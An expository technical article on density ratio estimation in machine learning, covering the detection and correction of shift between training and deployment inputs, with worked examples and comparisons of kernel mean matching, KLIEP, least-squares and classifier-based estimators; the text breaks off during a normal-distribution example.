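# Density ratio estimation for detecting and correcting distribution shift

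## What the density ratio is and how it serves both detection and correction

Density ratio estimation is a family of statistical methods that use two samples to estimate how much more common each kind of observation is in one population than in another. In machine learning, one population is usually the inputs used to train a model, and the other is the inputs the model receives after deployment. Their distributions are described by the training density p(x) and the deployment density q(x), where x may be a photograph, an email or a patient record.

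In practice, p and q often differ, although textbook methods assume they are the same. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a spam filter that takes a few years to develop and then faces new types of spam. The operator of such a model usually has labelled training data (inputs paired with the right answers) but only an unlabelled sample from deployment. Deployment labels are often absent or late, as *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) points out, so the operator cannot simply measure the model's current error.

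The density ratio is w(x) = q(x)/p(x), where p is the density of inputs in training and q is their density in deployment. An input with w(x) = 5 is five times as common in deployment as in training. Operators use the ratio to detect that the inputs have changed and to correct for the change by giving more weight to training examples that resemble deployment inputs. A larger difference between p and q is easier to detect but harder to correct for, because fewer training examples resemble the deployment inputs.

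### Covariate, label and concept shift

A supervised model predicts a label y from an input x, and the joint distribution of the pair can change in several ways. Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes but the relation of label to input stays the same (statisticians call an input variable a "covariate"). Amos Storkey's chapter in Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues' book gives the example of predicting lung cancer from smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how much people smoke, but not the risk at any given level of smoking.

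Under label shift, the frequencies of the labels change, but the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. For example, spam may rise from a fifth of all mail to half while the typical spam message looks the same. Storkey calls this prior probability shift, and Kimura and Hino (2024) call it target shift in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*. Under concept shift, the relationship between inputs and labels changes, as when users start marking as spam a newsletter they used to read.

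An unlabelled sample can fit more than one of these accounts. Suppose a word appears in 40% of spam and 10% of other mail, and 20% of the training mail is spam. The word then appears in 16% of training messages, and half of the messages containing it are spam. In deployment, it appears in 25% of messages. Under label shift, spam must have risen to 50% of mail, because 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%, and a message with the word is now spam with probability 0.8. Under covariate shift, that probability is still 0.5, and spam makes up only about 23% of mail. Both accounts fit the word's new frequency. With more features, the label-shift account may fail to fit, but covariate shift always fits because it allows any change in the inputs.

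Under label shift, the right weight is instead the ratio of label frequencies, here 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for spam and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for other mail. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) estimates that ratio from a labelled training sample and an unlabelled deployment sample, the same kinds of data used in the word count above.

The covariate shift assumption becomes testable once some deployment labels are available. Under this assumption, the ratio of the two joint distributions depends only on the input, and *Nonparametric inference for ratios of densities* (2025) develops a procedure for testing claims of this form. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) instead reweights one sample so that its input distribution matches the other's. Any remaining difference must then be in how the label depends on the input.

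### Correction: the weighting identity

Write ℓ(x, y) for the model's loss on one example, which may simply be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Under covariate shift,

```
deployment average of the loss
  = Σ q(x) q(y|x) ℓ(x, y)
  = Σ q(x) p(y|x) ℓ(x, y)           since q(y|x) = p(y|x)
  = Σ p(x) p(y|x) · w(x) · ℓ(x, y)   since q(x) = w(x) p(x)
  = training average of w(x) × loss
```

For continuous inputs, integrals replace the sums, as in Kimura and Hino's derivation. Importance weighting means multiplying each training example's loss by w(x).

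Suppose a model classifies photographs of three types. Most of its training photographs were taken during the day, but half of its deployment photographs are taken at night.

| Input type | p | q | w = q/p | Model error | p × error | p × w × error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1/3 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Dusk | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Night | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
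| Total | 1 | 1 | | | 0.10 | 0.24 |

The model is wrong on 10% of photographs in the training mix and on 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 24% in the deployment mix. Averaging the training errors with density ratio weights also gives 24%, and it requires no labels from deployment.

Developers also train models by minimising the weighted loss, though this does not always change what a flexible model learns. In both uses, the weighted average is less precise than an ordinary average over as many examples, because night photographs make up a tenth of the training data but carry half of the total weight. The effective sample size is the number of unweighted examples that would give about the same precision.

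Concept shift invalidates the second line of the derivation. If the correct labels for daytime photographs change so that the error there rises from 0.05 to 0.30, the true deployment error becomes 0.29. The weighted estimate stays at 0.24, and w does not change.

### Support: where no weights can help

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce. The identity needs the training support to cover the deployment support, because the third line divides by p(x).

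If the night photographs are removed from training, so that p = (2/3, 1/3, 0), and deployment stays the same, the weights for day and dusk become 0.3 and 0.9, and the weight for night is undefined because it is 0.5 divided by zero. The weighted training error is now 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.04, which covers only the day and dusk part of the deployment error. No other choice of weights fixes this, because any non-negative weights that average 1 give a figure between the day error of 0.05 and the dusk error of 0.10. The night error could be anything from 0 to 1, so the same training data are consistent with a deployment error anywhere from 0.04 to 0.54.

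The one visible sign of incomplete coverage is the average of the true weights over the training data. It is 1 when training covers deployment, but here it is 0.5, the share of deployment that training covers. An estimation method that forces the average to 1 removes this sign.

In the closing discussion in Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Shai Ben-David describes an extreme case in which the training distribution produces only inputs whose label is 1 and the deployment distribution produces only inputs whose label is 0. The same rule labels both, so the covariate shift assumption holds exactly, but nothing learned in training transfers. Ben-David concludes that the assumption has little content unless one also restricts the possible labelling rules, for instance to those that are roughly linear.

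Theoretical work tends to assume that this difficulty does not arise. *Density Ratio Estimation* (Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori, 2010) requires the denominator density to be strictly positive everywhere. Much other work, according to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), assumes that the ratio is bounded, or that it is unbounded but known exactly. In applications, overlap (how much of the deployment support the training data cover) is a matter of degree. If night photographs made up 0.1% of training, their weight would be 500, and a training set of 1,000 would contain about one of them.

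### Detection: the same function seen by a classifier

The ratio equals 1 for every input exactly when p and q are the same distribution, so a ratio other than 1 on inputs that occur means the distribution has shifted.

A domain classifier, trained to tell deployment inputs from training inputs, reveals such departures. If the two kinds of input are mixed in equal numbers, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an input x came from deployment as q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)) = w(x)/(1 + w(x)). The best possible classifier therefore depends on x only through w. Sugiyama and colleagues also invert this formula to recover w from a trained classifier's probabilities.

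For the photographs, those probabilities are 0.25 for day, 0.5 for dusk and 0.83 for night. The best classifier assigns day to training and night to deployment, and can assign dusk to either. If it assigns dusk to training, it correctly classifies 90% of training inputs and 50% of deployment inputs, an accuracy of 0.7. Its AUC is the chance that it scores a random deployment input above a random training input, counting ties as half. Here the AUC is 0.76, and 0.5 would be no better than chance.

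If we remove the night photographs from training again, the shift becomes impossible to correct but easier to detect, with the best accuracy rising from 0.7 to 0.75.

The usual distances between distributions are also averages of functions of w. The KL divergence is the average of log w(x) over deployment inputs, here 0.2 ln(1/3) + 0.3 ln 1 + 0.5 ln 5 = 0.585 nats, and it becomes infinite when training contains no night photographs. The total variation distance is half the average of |w(x) − 1| over training inputs, here 0.4. The best classifier's accuracy is 0.5 plus half the total variation distance, or 0.7.

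### Two-sample tests, and what a rejection leaves open

All these figures assume that the densities are known. Finite samples differ somewhat by chance even when p = q. A two-sample test assesses whether two samples come from the same distribution. It computes a statistic from the samples and rejects the null hypothesis that p = q if a value at least that extreme would be rare under that hypothesis.

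*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) uses a domain classifier's accuracy as the test statistic. The test pools the two samples, labels each input by its origin, trains the classifier on one part of the pool and measures its accuracy on the rest. With 100 held-out inputs, guessing gets about 50 right, with a standard deviation of 5. The best classifier for the photographs would get about 70, four standard deviations above chance. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (Cai, Goggin and Jiang, 2019) uses the classifier's probabilities instead of its accuracy to approximate the likelihood ratio test, the classical test based on ratios of densities.

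A rejection is evidence that p and q differ, but it does not establish that they differ by much. With a million held-out inputs, an accuracy of 50.2% is also four standard deviations above chance. A rejection also does not show whether the model got worse, because that depends on where the model errs, and w contains no information about errors. If the error column in the table were reversed, so that the model erred on 40% of day photographs and 5% of night ones, the weights and the test result would stay the same, but the error would fall from 0.275 to 0.135 in deployment.

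Hospital data show the same thing. Guan and Zhou (2026) ran a fixed tumour classifier on tissue images from five hospitals in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*. Three hospitals that shared a scanner type served as the reference, and the other two each used a different scanner. All four shift measures, including a domain classifier, clearly separated both new hospitals from the reference. The model's AUC for telling tumour from normal tissue fell by about 0.25 at one new hospital and rose by 0.03 to 0.05 at the other. Yet by one measure, the Mahalanobis distance, the hospital where AUC rose had shifted about twice as far as the one where it fell. Two hospitals and one model are too few to establish how common such cases are, but they show that the size of a shift can't be taken as a measure of the damage to performance.

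Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, therefore count an alarm on a benign shift as a false positive, and build a monitor that responds to signs of model failure rather than to any change in the inputs. Leest and colleagues point out that the same shift in the data can come from a real change in the population or from a fault in the software that prepares the model's inputs. If the cause is a fault, it is better to repair it than to reweight.

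### Where the idea came from

The weighting identity is older than machine learning. Andral (2022), in *An attempt to trace the birth of importance sampling*, finds it in a June 1949 paper by Herman Kahn of the RAND Corporation, one of several scientists studying how neutrons and gamma rays weaken in thick shields. Kahn drew simulated particles from a convenient distribution and used the density ratio to convert the results back to the true distribution. The method was first called quota sampling, and the term "importance sampling" appeared in print in 1950. The statistician W. Edwards Deming remarked that survey samplers had already known forms of it for many years. Kahn knew the ratio exactly because he could choose the sampling distribution, but a developer with a fixed training set has to estimate it.

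Causal inference uses closely related weights. In 1983 Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin introduced the propensity score, the probability that a person with characteristics x receives a treatment. Weighting each treated person by the inverse of that probability makes the treated group resemble the whole population. Similarly, if a training set is drawn from the deployment population by a process that favors some inputs over others, then w(x) is the overall probability of selection divided by the probability of selection given x. Kimura and Hino give this formula for sample selection bias. Causal inference also requires that everyone have some chance of treatment. This condition, called positivity, corresponds to the requirement that training data cover deployment.

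*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) introduced the density ratio to prediction and named covariate shift. The paper proves that, in large samples, w is the best weight when the model is too simple to represent the truth, and that equal weights are best when the model is correct. Shimodaira later recalled, in Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, coming up with the term for the title, and did not consider the weighting the paper's main contribution.

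Using classifiers for detection has a separate history, which *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) traces to a 2004 proposal by Friedman. By 2010 Sugiyama and colleagues were treating adaptation to shift, two-sample testing and outlier detection as uses of the same estimated ratio. They also warned against the obvious method of estimating p and q separately and dividing. Dividing by an estimated quantity can magnify its error, and the result is unreliable when the inputs have many dimensions.

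## Four ways to estimate the ratio, compared on simulated data

Estimating p and q separately and dividing is unreliable mainly because of errors in p. Suppose night photographs make up 1% of training data and 5% of deployment data, so their true weight is 5. Estimating the training share as 0.5% doubles the weight to 10, whereas a half-point error in the deployment share changes it only to 4.5 or 5.5. Huang, Smola and colleagues object to dividing for this reason in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data* (2006). They add that estimating two whole densities may be unnecessary when only the weights are needed.

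Feng and Tian (2024) give two more reasons in *Lecture 3*. Both densities can be jagged while their ratio is smooth, and smooth functions are easier to estimate. The ratio may also depend on fewer features than the densities do. If day and night photographs differed only in brightness, w would be a function of one number, but p and q would still have to describe every pixel.

Estimating the ratio directly can still require much more data when there are many features. One direct estimator, which Feng and Tian take from Kpotufe (2017), divides the share of deployment inputs within a distance r of x by the share of training inputs within r, and returns 0 where training inputs are too scarce. If w has a limited slope, the bound on this estimator's average error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/(2+d)), where n is the size of the smaller sample and d is the number of features. Halving the bound takes about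 8 times as much data with one feature and about 4,000 times as much with ten. The estimators described next need less data if a kernel or a set of features can capture the shape of w.

### Kernel mean matching

Kernel mean matching, which Huang and colleagues introduced, finds weights that make the training sample resemble the deployment sample. Matching only the average of each feature would leave many possible weightings, so the method compares the samples through a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 with distance, faster when the width σ is smaller. The Gaussian kernel corresponds to a map Φ from each input to infinitely many features, and two distributions with the same average Φ are identical.

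Write xᵢ for the training inputs, x′ⱼ for the deployment inputs and wᵢ for the weight of xᵢ. The problem is then

```
minimise    ‖ (1/n_train) Σ wᵢ Φ(xᵢ) − (1/n_deploy) Σ Φ(x′ⱼ) ‖²
subject to  0 ≤ wᵢ ≤ B   and   | average of wᵢ − 1 | ≤ ε
```

Up to scaling and a constant, the squared distance equals ½ wᵀKw − κᵀw, so minimizing it doesn't require computing Φ. The matrix K contains the similarity of every pair of training inputs, and κᵢ is large when many deployment inputs lie near xᵢ. The κ term raises the weights of training inputs in regions that are common in deployment, and the K term keeps near-identical training inputs from each receiving the full weight. The minimization is a quadratic program, for which standard software finds the best solution.

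The user has to choose B, ε and σ. Huang and colleagues set B = 1,000 and ε = (√n_train − 1)/√n_train. With 100 training examples, ε is 0.9, which is a loose constraint because it lets the average weight lie anywhere between 0.1 and 1.9.

They also prove a bound that gets looser as overlap gets worse. Even with the true weights, the gap between the two averages of Φ is bounded only by a multiple of √(B²/n_train + 1/n_deploy), where B is the largest weight. The number of features does not appear in the bound. With 1,000 deployment inputs, making the first term as small as the second takes 25,000 training inputs if B = 5, and 250 million if B = 500, the weight of night photographs that make up 0.1% of training. The result does not guarantee that the weights the program finds are close to the true ones.

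The method produces weights only for the training inputs, so different values of σ can't be compared on held-out data. A common rule sets σ to the median distance between inputs, but Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama (2009), in *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation*, see no strong justification for it.

Choosing the σ whose weights lead to the best final model is circular, as *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift* (Sugiyama, Nakajima et al., 2007) explains. An ordinary validation score on training data is biased under covariate shift, and correcting that bias requires weights that are already fixed.

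### KLIEP

Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues proposed the Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure, or KLIEP, to solve this tuning problem ("importance" is their word for the density ratio). KLIEP estimates a function, not a list of weights:

```
ŵ(x) = α₁ k(x, c₁) + … + α_b k(x, c_b),   with every α ≥ 0
```

The centres c are up to 100 randomly chosen deployment inputs, because w is largest where deployment inputs are common and training inputs are rare, and approximating a function takes more kernels where it is large.

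If ŵ is right, then ŵ(x)p(x) equals q(x). KLIEP minimises the KL divergence from q to ŵp:

```
KL = Σ q(x) log [ q(x) / (ŵ(x) p(x)) ]
   = Σ q(x) log w(x)  −  Σ q(x) log ŵ(x)
```

The first sum does not depend on ŵ, so KLIEP maximises only the second, which it estimates with the average of log ŵ over the deployment sample. Scaling ŵ up would raise that average without limit, so KLIEP also requires ŵ to average 1 over the training sample. It uses the training inputs only in this constraint. The algorithm takes a step that raises the average, restores the constraints and repeats. The problem is convex, so the algorithm cannot get stuck at a suboptimal solution. The maximum estimates the KL divergence between deployment and training, which was 0.585 nats for the photographs.

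To choose σ, the user splits the deployment inputs into, say, five parts. For each candidate σ, the user fits ŵ with one part left out, averages log ŵ on that part, and repeats this for the other parts. The user then picks the σ with the highest average over the five rounds. Only the deployment sample is split, which helps because unlabelled deployment inputs are usually plentiful. *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* (Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues, 2008), a longer version of the work, adds proofs of convergence.

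*Direct Density Ratio Estimation for Large-scale Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Tsuboi, Kashima and colleagues, 2009) replaces the sum of kernels with the exponential of a weighted sum of features, divided by that exponential's average over the training data. This keeps ŵ positive without a constraint. With no penalty, the fitted ŵ makes each feature's weighted average over the training data equal its average over the deployment data. Fitting therefore needs only these averages from the deployment data, which the user can compute once, even from a million inputs.

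### Unconstrained least-squares fitting

Kanamori and colleagues fit the ratio by least squares instead. The squared error involves the unknown w, but expanding the square removes it:

```
½ Σ p(x) (ŵ(x) − w(x))²
   = ½ Σ p(x) ŵ(x)²  −  Σ q(x) ŵ(x)  +  constant      since w(x) p(x) = q(x)
```

The training sample estimates the first sum and the deployment sample estimates the second. With the same kernel model as in KLIEP, the objective becomes ½ αᵀHα − hᵀα. Each entry of H is the training average of a product of two kernels, and each entry of h is the deployment average of one kernel. Adding a penalty (λ/2)αᵀα to keep the coefficients small gives a solution in one line:

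```
α = max(0, (H + λI)⁻¹ h)
```

An earlier form of the method required α ≥ 0 during the fit. Its algorithm for trying many values of λ accumulated numerical errors, so Kanamori and colleagues dropped the requirement, which is why they call the method unconstrained. They set negative coefficients to zero after the fit instead. The user tunes σ and λ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which removes one training and one deployment input at a time and scores the fit on them. A matrix identity gives all these scores with about as much computation as a single fit.

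The λ penalty distorts the weights most where training data are scarcest, as the three photograph types show. If we replace the kernels with one indicator function per type, H is diagonal with entries 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and h is (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The solution is the true ratio, (1/3, 1, 5), at λ = 0, but becomes (0.29, 0.75, 2.5) at λ = 0.1. The penalty halves the night weight but reduces the day weight by only a seventh, because night has the smallest entry in H. The weighted error is then 0.13, or 0.20 after dividing by the average weight, compared with a true deployment error of 0.24.

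The kernel width also matters. In one demonstration, Kanamori and colleagues drew 200 training inputs from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and 1,000 deployment inputs from one with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.25. A width of 0.1 gave an estimate with sharp peaks, and a width of 1 flattened the estimate. Cross-validation chose 0.3, which followed the true curve reasonably well. The true ratio reaches its maximum of about 29 at x = 2.33. On average, fewer than one of the 200 training inputs would lie beyond that point, so the deployment sample supplies most of the information about the peak.

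### The domain classifier

As the equal-sample case above showed, a domain classifier also gives the ratio. Kanamori and colleagues trace this approach to Qin (1998), Cheng and Chu (2004) and Bickel and colleagues (2007). If we pool samples of any size and apply Bayes' rule to each density,

```
q(x)/p(x) = P(x | deployment) / P(x | training)

          = [ P(deployment | x) P(x) / P(deployment) ]
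            ÷ [ P(training | x) P(x) / P(training) ]

          = [ P(training) / P(deployment) ] × [ P(deployment | x) / P(training | x) ]

          ≈ (n_train / n_deploy) × P(deployment | x) / P(training | x)
```

The last factor is the classifier's odds that x came from deployment. The factor in front corrects for the sizes of the samples, which have nothing to do with how common x is in either population. For night photographs, which are 10% of training and 50% of deployment:

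| Sample sizes (training, deployment) | Night photographs in each | Probability of deployment | Odds | n_train/n_deploy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 100 and 500 | 0.83 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 10,000 and 1,000 | 1,000 and 500 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |

In the second row, a night photograph is more likely to come from training than from deployment, but its weight is 5. Leaving out the correction would make every weight ten times too small. This does no harm if the developer later divides the weights by their average, but an error estimate that uses the weights as they are would also be ten times too small. A developer who first resamples the pool to contain equal numbers of training and deployment photographs should leave the correction out.

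Logistic regression is the standard choice of classifier. It models the log-odds as a weighted sum of features, so the estimated ratio is the exponential of such a sum, the same form that Tsuboi and colleagues used. Existing classification software can fit the model, and the user tunes the features and the penalty by ordinary cross-validation. According to the 2010 review by Sugiyama and colleagues, logistic regression has the smallest large-sample variance in a broad class of estimators if the true log-ratio has the assumed form. They expect that it usually won't in practice, and in that case they prefer KLIEP or least squares.

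### Calibration and predictions on new inputs

Even a classifier that separates the samples as well as possible gives bad weights if it isn't calibrated. In a calibrated classifier, about 80% of the inputs given probability 0.8 came from deployment. Small errors in probabilities near 1 matter most, because a probability of 0.95 corresponds to odds of 19 and one of 0.99 to odds of 99.

Suppose an overconfident classifier doubles all the log-odds for the photographs, so that the probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.83 become 0.1, 0.5 and 0.96. The order of the types doesn't change, so the AUC is still 0.76. But the weights become 1/9, 1 and 25, and the weighted error is 1.03, even though an error rate cannot exceed 1. Dividing by the average weight of 2.87 lowers the estimate to 0.36, still far above the true 0.24. A good AUC is therefore enough for detection but not for correction. Accuracy is no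 better a guide, because it depends only on which side of a threshold each probability falls. To check calibration, one can group held-out inputs by predicted probability and compare each prediction with the actual share of deployment inputs in the group.

Any method can produce a miscalibrated ratio. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks Under Covariate Shift* (Enabe and Provasi, 2026) splits the error of a weighted estimate into bias and the sampling error of the weighted average. The bias is the training average of (w − ŵ) times the loss, where w is the true ratio and ŵ is the estimated ratio. More labelled examples reduce the sampling error but not the bias. If the loss is at most 1, the bias is at most the training average of |w − ŵ|.

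A quick check is to average ŵ over the training data, which should give 1 if the training data covers the deployment inputs. The overconfident classifier fails this check, with an average of 2.87. An average below 1 is harder to interpret, because it can come from a heavy penalty, poor calibration or deployment inputs that are missing from the training data.

Being able to compute weights for new inputs also helps prevent overfitting. A flexible classifier can memorise the pool it was fitted on, giving each training input a probability near 0 of coming from deployment and hence a weight near 0. To avoid this, one can fit the classifier on part of the pool and compute weights for the rest. The same approach works for KLIEP and least squares, which also give a value for any input, but not for kernel mean matching in its original form.

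### What the estimators have in common

The four methods give the same answer when inputs fall into a few types, each type has its own weight ŵ, fitted without a penalty, and kernel mean matching uses a kernel that equals 1 for two inputs of the same type and 0 otherwise. Let p̂ and q̂ be the observed shares of a type in the two samples.

| Estimator | Problem to solve | Day, dusk, night | Day and dusk, if training lacks night |
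|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel mean matching | minimise Σ (p̂ŵ − q̂)² | 1/3, 1, 5 | 0.3, 0.9 |
| KLIEP | maximise Σ q̂ log ŵ with Σ p̂ŵ = 1 | 1/3, 1, 5 | 0.6, 1.8 |
| Least squares | minimise Σ (½p̂ŵ² − q̂ŵ) | 1/3, 1, 5 | 0.3, 0.9 |
| Domain classifier | fit the share of deployment inputs in each type | 1/3, 1, 5 | 0.3, 0.9 |

When all three types appear in the training data, every method returns q̂/p̂, the ratio of observed frequencies. For KLIEP, setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives q̂/ŵ = p̂, and so ŵ = q̂/p̂.

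The last column repeats the case in which training has no night photographs. KLIEP doubles the other two weights because its constraint forces them to average 1. This doubles the weighted error from 0.04 to 0.08, and the average weight no longer shows that half of deployment is missing from training. The other methods keep the average at 0.5, though kernel mean matching does so only because its constraint on the average is loose.

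Real inputs such as photographs almost never repeat exactly, so counting is impossible and every method has to use information from similar inputs. The methods differ mainly in how they do this smoothing, which can also hide missing coverage. Suppose that in the last column the kernel similarity between dusk and night is 0.5 instead of 0. Kernel mean matching then raises the dusk weight from 0.9 to 1.65, using dusk photographs to stand in for night ones, and the average weight rises from 0.5 to 0.75. In least squares with one indicator per type, a penalty of λ = 0.1 gives the missing night type a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. With λ = 0.01, the weight is 50. Both weights come from the penalty, since the training sample contains no night photographs.

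The 2010 review by Sugiyama and colleagues puts KLIEP and least squares into one formula. Take any strictly convex function f. The Bregman divergence between w and ŵ is the gap at w between f and its tangent at ŵ. Averaged over training, it is

```
Σ p(x) [ f(w) − f(ŵ) − f′(ŵ)(w − ŵ) ]
   = constant + Σ p(x) [ f′(ŵ)ŵ − f(ŵ) ] − Σ q(x) f′(ŵ)
```

The second line again uses w(x)p(x) = q(x), and leaves only averages that we can estimate from the two samples. Choosing f(t) = ½(t − 1)² gives least squares. Choosing f(t) = t log t − t gives KLIEP once we fix the average weight at 1. Choosing f(t) = t log t − (1 + t) log(1 + t) gives the loss of logistic regression with samples of equal size. Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori show that this framework includes the existing approaches as special cases, and derive a new robust estimator from it. Tsuboi and colleagues found that one way of fitting their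 exponential version of KLIEP, by driving the squared gradient to zero, has exactly the same objective as kernel mean matching when there is no penalty.

The choice of f determines which errors increase the divergence most. The table gives the divergence for a single input whose estimated weight is twice the true one.

| Loss | True weight 1/3, estimate 2/3 | True weight 5, estimate 10 |
|---|---|---|
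| Least squares | 0.056 | 12.5 |
| KLIEP | 0.10 | 1.5 |
| Logistic regression | 0.067 | 0.17 |

If the model for ŵ is too simple to fit everywhere, least squares will fit the large weights more accurately and the weights of common inputs less accurately. Logistic regression penalises these two kinds of error much more evenly, so it can leave large weights badly wrong with little increase in its loss, even though those weights contribute most to a weighted average.

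### Comparisons on simulated and benchmark data

The papers that introduced these methods compared them on small problems. In the KLIEP paper, Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues drew training inputs from a standard normal distribution in d dimensions and 1,000 deployment inputs from the same distribution with the first coordinate shifted by 1. The true ratio is exp(x₁ − ½), which depends only on the first coordinate, whatever the value of d. In one series they fixed the training sample at 100 inputs and varied d from 1 to 20, and in the other they fixed d at 10 and varied the training sample from 50 to 150. They ran each setting 100 times.

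They scored each method by the mean squared difference between estimated and true weights, after scaling both sets to sum to 1, so errors in the overall scale of the weights don't affect the score. The published curves lie on an axis from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³. For comparison, giving all 100 training inputs equal weight would score a little under 2 × 10⁻⁴.

A kernel density estimate places a small bump on every observation and adds the bumps up. Dividing two such estimates gave errors that rose sharply with the dimension d. KLIEP, logistic regression and kernel mean matching all did better when their kernel widths suited the data. With widths chosen by cross-validation, KLIEP had significantly smaller errors than logistic regression.

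That last result did not hold when the tuning changed. Kanamori and colleagues repeated the design and noted that the KLIEP paper had used logistic regression without a penalty. With a penalty, logistic regression was the best existing method, and least squares matched its accuracy and ran about five times faster, including tuning. Kernel mean matching did poorly with the median rule for σ. Tsuboi and colleagues also reduced the deployment standard deviation to 0.75, which makes the ratio depend on every coordinate. In their test, penalized logistic regression and penalized exponential KLIEP slightly beat the original KLIEP, which had no penalty.

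The KLIEP paper also tested whether the weights improve predictions. It used nine benchmark data sets with 7 to 21 features, 100 training examples and 500 deployment inputs, again over 100 runs. The table shows the mean deployment error relative to training without weights, for three of the data sets and averaged over all nine. Of the ten kernel widths tested for kernel mean matching, the paper reports three and the table includes two.

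| Data set (features) | KLIEP | Two density estimates | Kernel mean matching, σ = 0.3 | Kernel mean matching, σ = 1 | Logistic regression, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kin-8fm (8) | 0.86 | 1.12 | 0.98 | 1.95 | 1.29 |
| abalone (7) | 0.94 | 1.02 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| ringnorm (20) | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Average of nine | 0.94 | 1.07 | 0.98 | 1.20 | 1.06 |

KLIEP's average gain was 6%, and the standard deviation of its errors across runs averaged 0.35. Changing the kernel width σ in kernel mean matching changed the average error by 22 points, far more than the difference between KLIEP and kernel mean matching at the better width. Using poorly tuned weights often gave worse results than using no weights.

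The shift in these benchmarks was also mild. The experimenters scaled one randomly chosen feature to between 0 and 1, and accepted a candidate deployment input with probability min(1, 4x²), where x is the value of that feature. If the feature were spread evenly, the largest true weight would be only 1.5. The results are therefore weak evidence about cases in which some inputs have weights of 50 or 500.

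Huang and colleagues had found kernel mean matching more effective. In 23 benchmark experiments with deliberately biased training samples, it always improved on unweighted training, and in 13 it was the most accurate method, beating even weights from the known selection probabilities. It also beat weighting by the true density ratio over 100 trials of a simulated regression with 100 training and 100 deployment inputs.

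Estimated weights can outperform the true ratio because they can correct for chance variation in the training sample as well as for the shift. If night photographs happen to make up 12% of a training sample instead of 10%, and day and dusk shrink in proportion, the true weights give night about 55% of the total weight. Weights estimated from the observed frequencies, including 0.5/0.12 = 4.17 for night, give it exactly the 50% it has in deployment.

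In each of these four papers, the paper's own method performed best or about level with the best. The papers date from 2006 to 2009, and their main comparisons used about a hundred training inputs with at most a few dozen features. They give good evidence that dividing density estimates works poorly as the number of dimensions increases and that tuning matters, but they do not establish how the methods rank on images or text.

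### Guarantees and neural estimators since 2025

The early papers left open how much data a weighted estimate needs. In *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, Adil and Błasiok (2025) study how to estimate the deployment average of an unknown function with values between −1 and 1, such as a model's loss, to within an error ε. They prove what they describe as the first end-to-end guarantee for the popular classifier method. It covers logistic regression when p and q belong to the same exponential family (a class that includes the normal and Poisson distributions), and kernel logistic regression when the kernel can represent the log-ratio. The number of samples grows at most as B⁴Dε⁻⁸, where B measures how far apart the distributions are and D is the number of parameters in the family or, in the kernel case, a bound on the kernel. Halving ε multiplies this bound by 256, so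 the result shows that the method works in principle but is not a practical guide to sample size.

The same paper finds that separate density estimates are nevertheless good enough if large ratios are rare in deployment, the estimate of p is more accurate than the estimate of q by a factor of B, and training examples whose estimated ratio exceeds B are discarded. Discarding them keeps a few inaccurate ratios from dominating the average. The result helps only when the densities are easy to learn, as normal distributions are. For two normal distributions in d dimensions that are close to each other, about d²/ε² samples suffice.

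Adil and Błasiok also point out that the standard analysis of kernel mean matching does not explain why it often does better in experiments than a much simpler method. The simpler method learns the function from the training data and averages its predictions over the deployment inputs, without weights. Both methods have the same guarantee, which requires on the order of (MB/ε)² training samples, where B bounds the ratio and M measures how complicated the function is.

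Recent work on neural networks has concentrated on keeping the learned ratio calibrated. Enabe and Provasi train a network to output ŵ(x) under hard constraints. The output must average 1 over the training data, and the weighted training averages of chosen features must equal their deployment averages. A penalty on the average of ŵ² discourages extreme weights, which helps keep the effective sample size high. They combine this network with a PAC-Bayes bound, which guarantees a limit on the average error of a distribution of models. The bound holds at every sample size above a minimum, so a developer can stop training early without invalidating it.

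Enabe and Provasi tested the method on shifted normal distributions, where they knew the true ratio, and on public tabular data with natural shifts. The method gave calibrated ratios and a lower deployment error than unweighted training or the older direct estimators. In one test, a simpler version of the bound, for a single fixed sample size, held less often than it should have. The shortfall grew with the amount of label shift, which violates the covariate shift assumption.

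Where training does not cover deployment, forcing ŵ to average 1 inflates the remaining weights, as it does in KLIEP.

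## Two normal distributions: easier to detect, harder to correct

Two normal distributions show how far apart training and deployment can be before reweighting fails, even with a perfectly known ratio. Suppose training inputs follow N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and deployment inputs follow N(δ, 1), the same curve moved to the right by δ. The ratio of the densities is

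```
w(x) = exp(−(x − δ)²/2) / exp(−x²/2) = exp(δx − δ²/2)
```

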